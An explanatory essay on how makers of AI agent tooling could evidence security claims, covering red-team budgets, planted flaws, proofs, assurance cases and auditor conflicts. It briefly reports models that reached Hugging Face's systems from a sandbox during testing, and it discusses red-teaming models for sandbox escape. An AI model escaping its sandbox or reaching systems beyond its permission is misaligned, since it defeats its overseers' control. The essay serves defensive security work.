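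Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing the attack itself. If the attacker may change a picture without limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. A lower rate means something is wrong with the attack, so its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works. Similarly, the maker of a file tool can switch off the directory check and confirm that the red team then escapes the permitted directory.

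Researchers who test their own defences with adaptive attacks often miss the attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Nasr and colleagues did much the same to twelve defences for language models five years later. Designers have little reason to keep looking once their own attacks fail, so the adaptive attack should be carried out by somebody who would be pleased to see the defence fail.

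### Writing down the doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and records the doubts about each link. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a version called a safety case. Part of an assurance case for the file tool might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every function opens files through one checked routine | An automatic search of the source for other calls that open files | A library that the tool uses may open files itself |
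| The routine never opens a path that leads outside "/data/work" | A machine-checked proof | The proof assumes that the operating system opens files as documented |
| No file inside the directory also has a name outside it | A scan for hard links when the tool starts | Somebody may create a hard link after the scan |

Writing down the first step gives the maker a reason to examine every function, including a search function like the one in Eve's report. The third row shows why doubts should be listed beside the evidence. The scan may pass every time, and an ordinary test report would record only the passes, but the table also records that an attacker with an account on the machine might get around the scan. The maker could repeat the scan whenever the tool opens a file, leaving only a brief gap, or limit the claim to attackers who cannot create links.

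### Where demands for evidence should stop

A reviewer can always think of another doubt, and *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why observation alone cannot end the doubts. For example, no observation can disprove the claim that somebody will eventually guess a certain six-character password, because a password that nobody has guessed yet may still be guessed. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not refute the claim.

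Claims that a precaution is necessary can't be refuted by observation either. Suppose a reviewer insists that no file tool is secure without an outside red team. To refute this, the maker would have to point to a tool that is secure without one, and nobody can observe that a tool is secure. By contrast, one successful attack on a red-teamed tool would refute the claim that a red team is *sufficient*. New evidence can therefore add requirements but never remove them, so in Herley's words they can only "ratchet upward".

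The accumulated requirements can become impossible to meet. Using a different password for every account is good protection against a leak at one of them. But Herley cites a calculation that remembering random passwords of only moderate strength for 100 accounts would mean memorizing as much information as the first 1,362 digits of π.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference counts against it. Planted flaws make this possible for agent tooling. If, over many trials, a second red team never finds a planted flaw that the first one missed, the maker has some reason to drop the requirement for a second team. This evidence is only as good as the planted flaws.

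The conditions also have to be definite. Herley objects to phrases such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. A stated attack budget avoids this problem, and the maker has to provide evidence only about attackers within the budget. If one of them succeeds, the claim was false, and the maker has to repair the tool or claim less. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this approach to security claims in general. It compares them to scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which researchers improve by finding counterexamples.

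### What current rules require

Official work on the security of AI agents is at an early stage. In August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public for information on securing agents. Neither step set a standard of evidence that makers must meet.

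The nearest deadlines come from a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported its signing in September. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

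The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is close to a security claim about agent tooling, because sandboxes and permission checks would have to enforce much of it. But "unexpected" is vague, and the wording doesn't specify an attacker or a budget. The auditors will have to settle these points before they can decide whether a company meets the goal.

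In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and protection against misuse after release. A model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage.

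Sandboxing failed in July, when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities. The attacker in a sandbox's safety case should therefore be the model inside it, with as many attempts as it could make during training or testing.

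Legal duties are also growing. OpenAI (2026) published a framework relating its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company also supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. These measures concern AI developers, and the developer of a small file server that their models use may have no comparable duty.

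Experts still consider much of the groundwork unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas where progress would improve AI security. They ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, audit protocols seventh and formal verification of security properties ninth. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness.

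### A graded standard

The scheme below combines these practices and is not an existing standard. Makers choose how much to claim, and that choice determines what evidence they must provide.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What the maker discloses | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists known attacks | Replays of every published attack on this type of tool, with variations; each replay must succeed on a copy that has the flaw | Version, settings, list of attacks and its date | Any change to the code; any new published attack |
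| Withstood a stated search | Fuzzing, property-based tests or an AI code review, with an oracle for the claimed property; the share of planted flaws found | Types of input generated and left out, number of runs, model used | Any change to the code; a new type of input; a stronger model |
| Resists an attacker with budget B | Repeated attacks by outsiders with the source code, a private copy and all of B each time; at least two different models | Each part of B, the accepted chance of success, and all successes, refusals and repairs | Any change to the code; a stronger or cheaper model; an expiry date |
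| Cannot happen under assumptions A | A machine-checked proof about the code that runs, or a test of every possible case; tests of the assumptions where possible | The theorem, A, the trusted base, all unproved code, and instructions for rerunning the proof | Any change to the code, compiler or platform; evidence against an assumption |

The second claim only describes something that happened, so it doesn't need a budget. It is useful to a reader who can judge the search, but a maker should not present it as a promise about attackers.

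For the third claim, the maker has to decide what chance of a successful attack is acceptable. If every attack starts afresh, the calculation is the same as for passing tests. To be 95% confident that an attack with budget B has at most a 50% chance of success, the maker needs to run five attacks and see them all fail. For 20% the number is 14, and for 5% it is 59. If B is $1,000 of computing, these tests cost $5,000, $14,000 and $59,000 for each attacking model. The calculation counts whole attacks, not single requests, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. If an attack succeeds, the maker repairs the flaw and starts the count again.

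The result covers only the models and instructions that the red team used. Gray Swan's stronger attacker did far better than its predecessor with the same number of attempts, so a budget in dollars or attempts means little unless the maker also identifies the attacker. Falling prices matter too, because $1,000 then pays for a longer search.

A stronger model should trigger a retest because null results lose value as attackers improve. Common Criteria already has a limited rule of this kind for products built from previously evaluated parts. Evaluators may normally skip flaws that were already public when those parts were evaluated, but they must look again at any that new technology has made much easier to exploit.

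That rule covers only known flaws. For unknown ones, the maker can keep a secret set of copies of the tool with planted flaws and try each major new model on them. If the previous attackers found five of ten planted flaws and the new model finds nine, the old result should no longer count until somebody repeats the attacks on the real tool. This test takes much less work than repeating every attack for each new model.

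A better model cannot make a sound proof invalid, but it may find a false assumption or a flaw in code the proof doesn't cover. According to Herley, if a maker wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. Nothing will ever expose the opposite mistake, of assuming attackers can do something they can't, so the maker may keep paying for an unnecessary defence.

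Makers can use different rows for different parts of a product. They might prove a claim about the path check and give a budget for the model's resistance to hidden instructions, since nobody can yet specify that resistance precisely enough to prove it. They then have to check the parts together, because one part can disable another, as when an allow rule disabled the sandbox in Codex CLI. Common Criteria requires evaluators to reconsider known flaws that were harmless in the individual components, because the combined product may make them exploitable.

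### Grading the allowed-directory tool

Here is how a maker might apply the scheme to a Linux version of the file tool. The budget and number of runs are only examples.

| Claim | Evidence | Disclosure | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This version refuses every escape published before December 2026" | Requests for neighbouring directories, paths with "..", links to files and folders, searches through links, and thousands of attempts to swap a file for a link | The attacks replayed; Windows not tested | A new version, or a new report about any file server |
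| "100 million generated requests produced no escape" | A generator that creates links and neighbouring directories and calls every function; random markers in outside files; detection of the old prefix, link and search flaws when restored | No other program changed the disk during the run | A new function, or a model that writes a better generator |
| "With $1,000 of computing, either of two named models has at most a 20% chance of an escape" | 14 fresh attacks with each model, all unsuccessful, by attackers who can send any request and create links in "/data/work" | The models, their instructions and refusals, and any flaws repaired | A new version, a stronger model or lower prices |
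| "No request can read or change a file outside the directory, under assumptions A" | A proof that covers every function and allows other programs to change the disk at any time | A: the operating system's combined check-and-open operation works; the allowed directory is fixed at start-up; no file inside has another name outside | A new kernel, compiler or function, or the discovery of such a hard link |

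The reference server's original one-sentence promise has the same form as the last claim, but it came with no proof or stated assumptions, and the two flaws Beber found showed that it was false. The newer warning about hard links adds one of the missing assumptions.

That assumption is often false for projects that use the package manager pnpm. The maker could have the tool refuse any file with more than one name, but that would block many of those projects' files. Or the maker could define "outside" by the name in the request and state that an edit may also change a file elsewhere. Users could check either claim, but those who keep sensitive files in shared storage would want to know which one the maker chose.

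Not everyone needs the strongest claim. A programmer who uses the tool on a disposable virtual machine may be satisfied with the first row. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers on a machine that also holds customer records should ask for the last row for the tool itself and the third row for the model's decisions.

### The cost to small projects

Twenty-eight attacks at $1,000 each cost $28,000, which is too much for most volunteers who give away a file server. They can still make the first claim, because the tests run in seconds and maintainers of similar tools can share them. A project can also make no security claim, as the maintainers of the reference file server nearly do in their disclaimer. If a company builds a product on such a server, it makes the promise to its customers and should pay for the evidence.

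*Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, fixes the evaluation effort in advance, which limits the cost and makes it predictable. It includes estimates of the work for each task and the skills evaluators need. A real attacker can continue after the evaluators' time runs out, so the result supports a claim only about an attacker who spends no more effort than the evaluators did.

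For a small tool, a proof may eventually be cheaper than repeated red-teaming. The maker has to pay for more red-teaming whenever a much stronger model appears, but can recheck a proof automatically and needs a new one only when something the proof depends on changes. Anthropic's recent proofs suggest that the initial cost of a proof is falling quickly, although somebody still has to write and review the specification.

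### Disclosure that helps attackers

Publishing a list of unproved code and untested inputs shows attackers where to look, although if the tool is open source, they can work out much of the list themselves. Keeping the list secret helps more when attackers cannot see the system, but perhaps not much, since most of Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON worked even without knowledge of its design.

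The objection is much stronger for unpatched flaws. The vendor of the reference file server took three months to release a patch after Beber's report, and publishing a working exploit before then would have endangered its users. The maker should therefore publish the scope, budget and overall result, but give details of open flaws only to the assessor until a patch is available. While a flaw is open, the maker must also withdraw any claim the flaw refutes. Planted flaws must stay secret too.

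### Assessors who depend on the company

The companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to disappoint a client. People who help write the rules can have a similar conflict of interest. Three of the twelve contributors to Gekker and colleagues' study work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The study discloses this. RAND, the research organisation that managed its review, used reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome and had to consider whether the method could favour the contributors' companies. The rankings are still useful, but they are weaker evidence of what the field needs than a survey by people with no financial interest in the results would be.

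Disclosure and outside review would help with audits too. Better still, a third party could plant flaws in some copies of the product without telling the assessor which ones. An assessor who finds only two of ten planted flaws has done poor work or lacks the skill, regardless of who paid for the audit. The maker can also pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for each confirmed flaw. The contract should let the assessor publish the result without the maker's approval, apart from a delay for flaws that are still open. Over time, buyers could compare assessors by how many serious flaws other people later found in products those assessors had passed.

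### Paperwork in place of evidence

A long assurance case can look convincing even if nobody has questioned it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the document was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Those who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Software makers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Cryspen's status table listed modules as verified although, according to Kobeissi, the build settings skipped their proofs.

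Requiring evidence that somebody else can reproduce would be more useful than requiring more documents, which would probably make matters worse. Common Criteria requires evaluators to describe their penetration tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them and get an equivalent result. Makers of agent tooling could publish a command that reruns each test or proof on the version they ship. A buyer could then choose one test at random and ask for a copy of the tool with the flaw that test is meant to detect put back in. If the test still passes on that copy, it cannot detect the flaw, and the maker should not count it as evidence.
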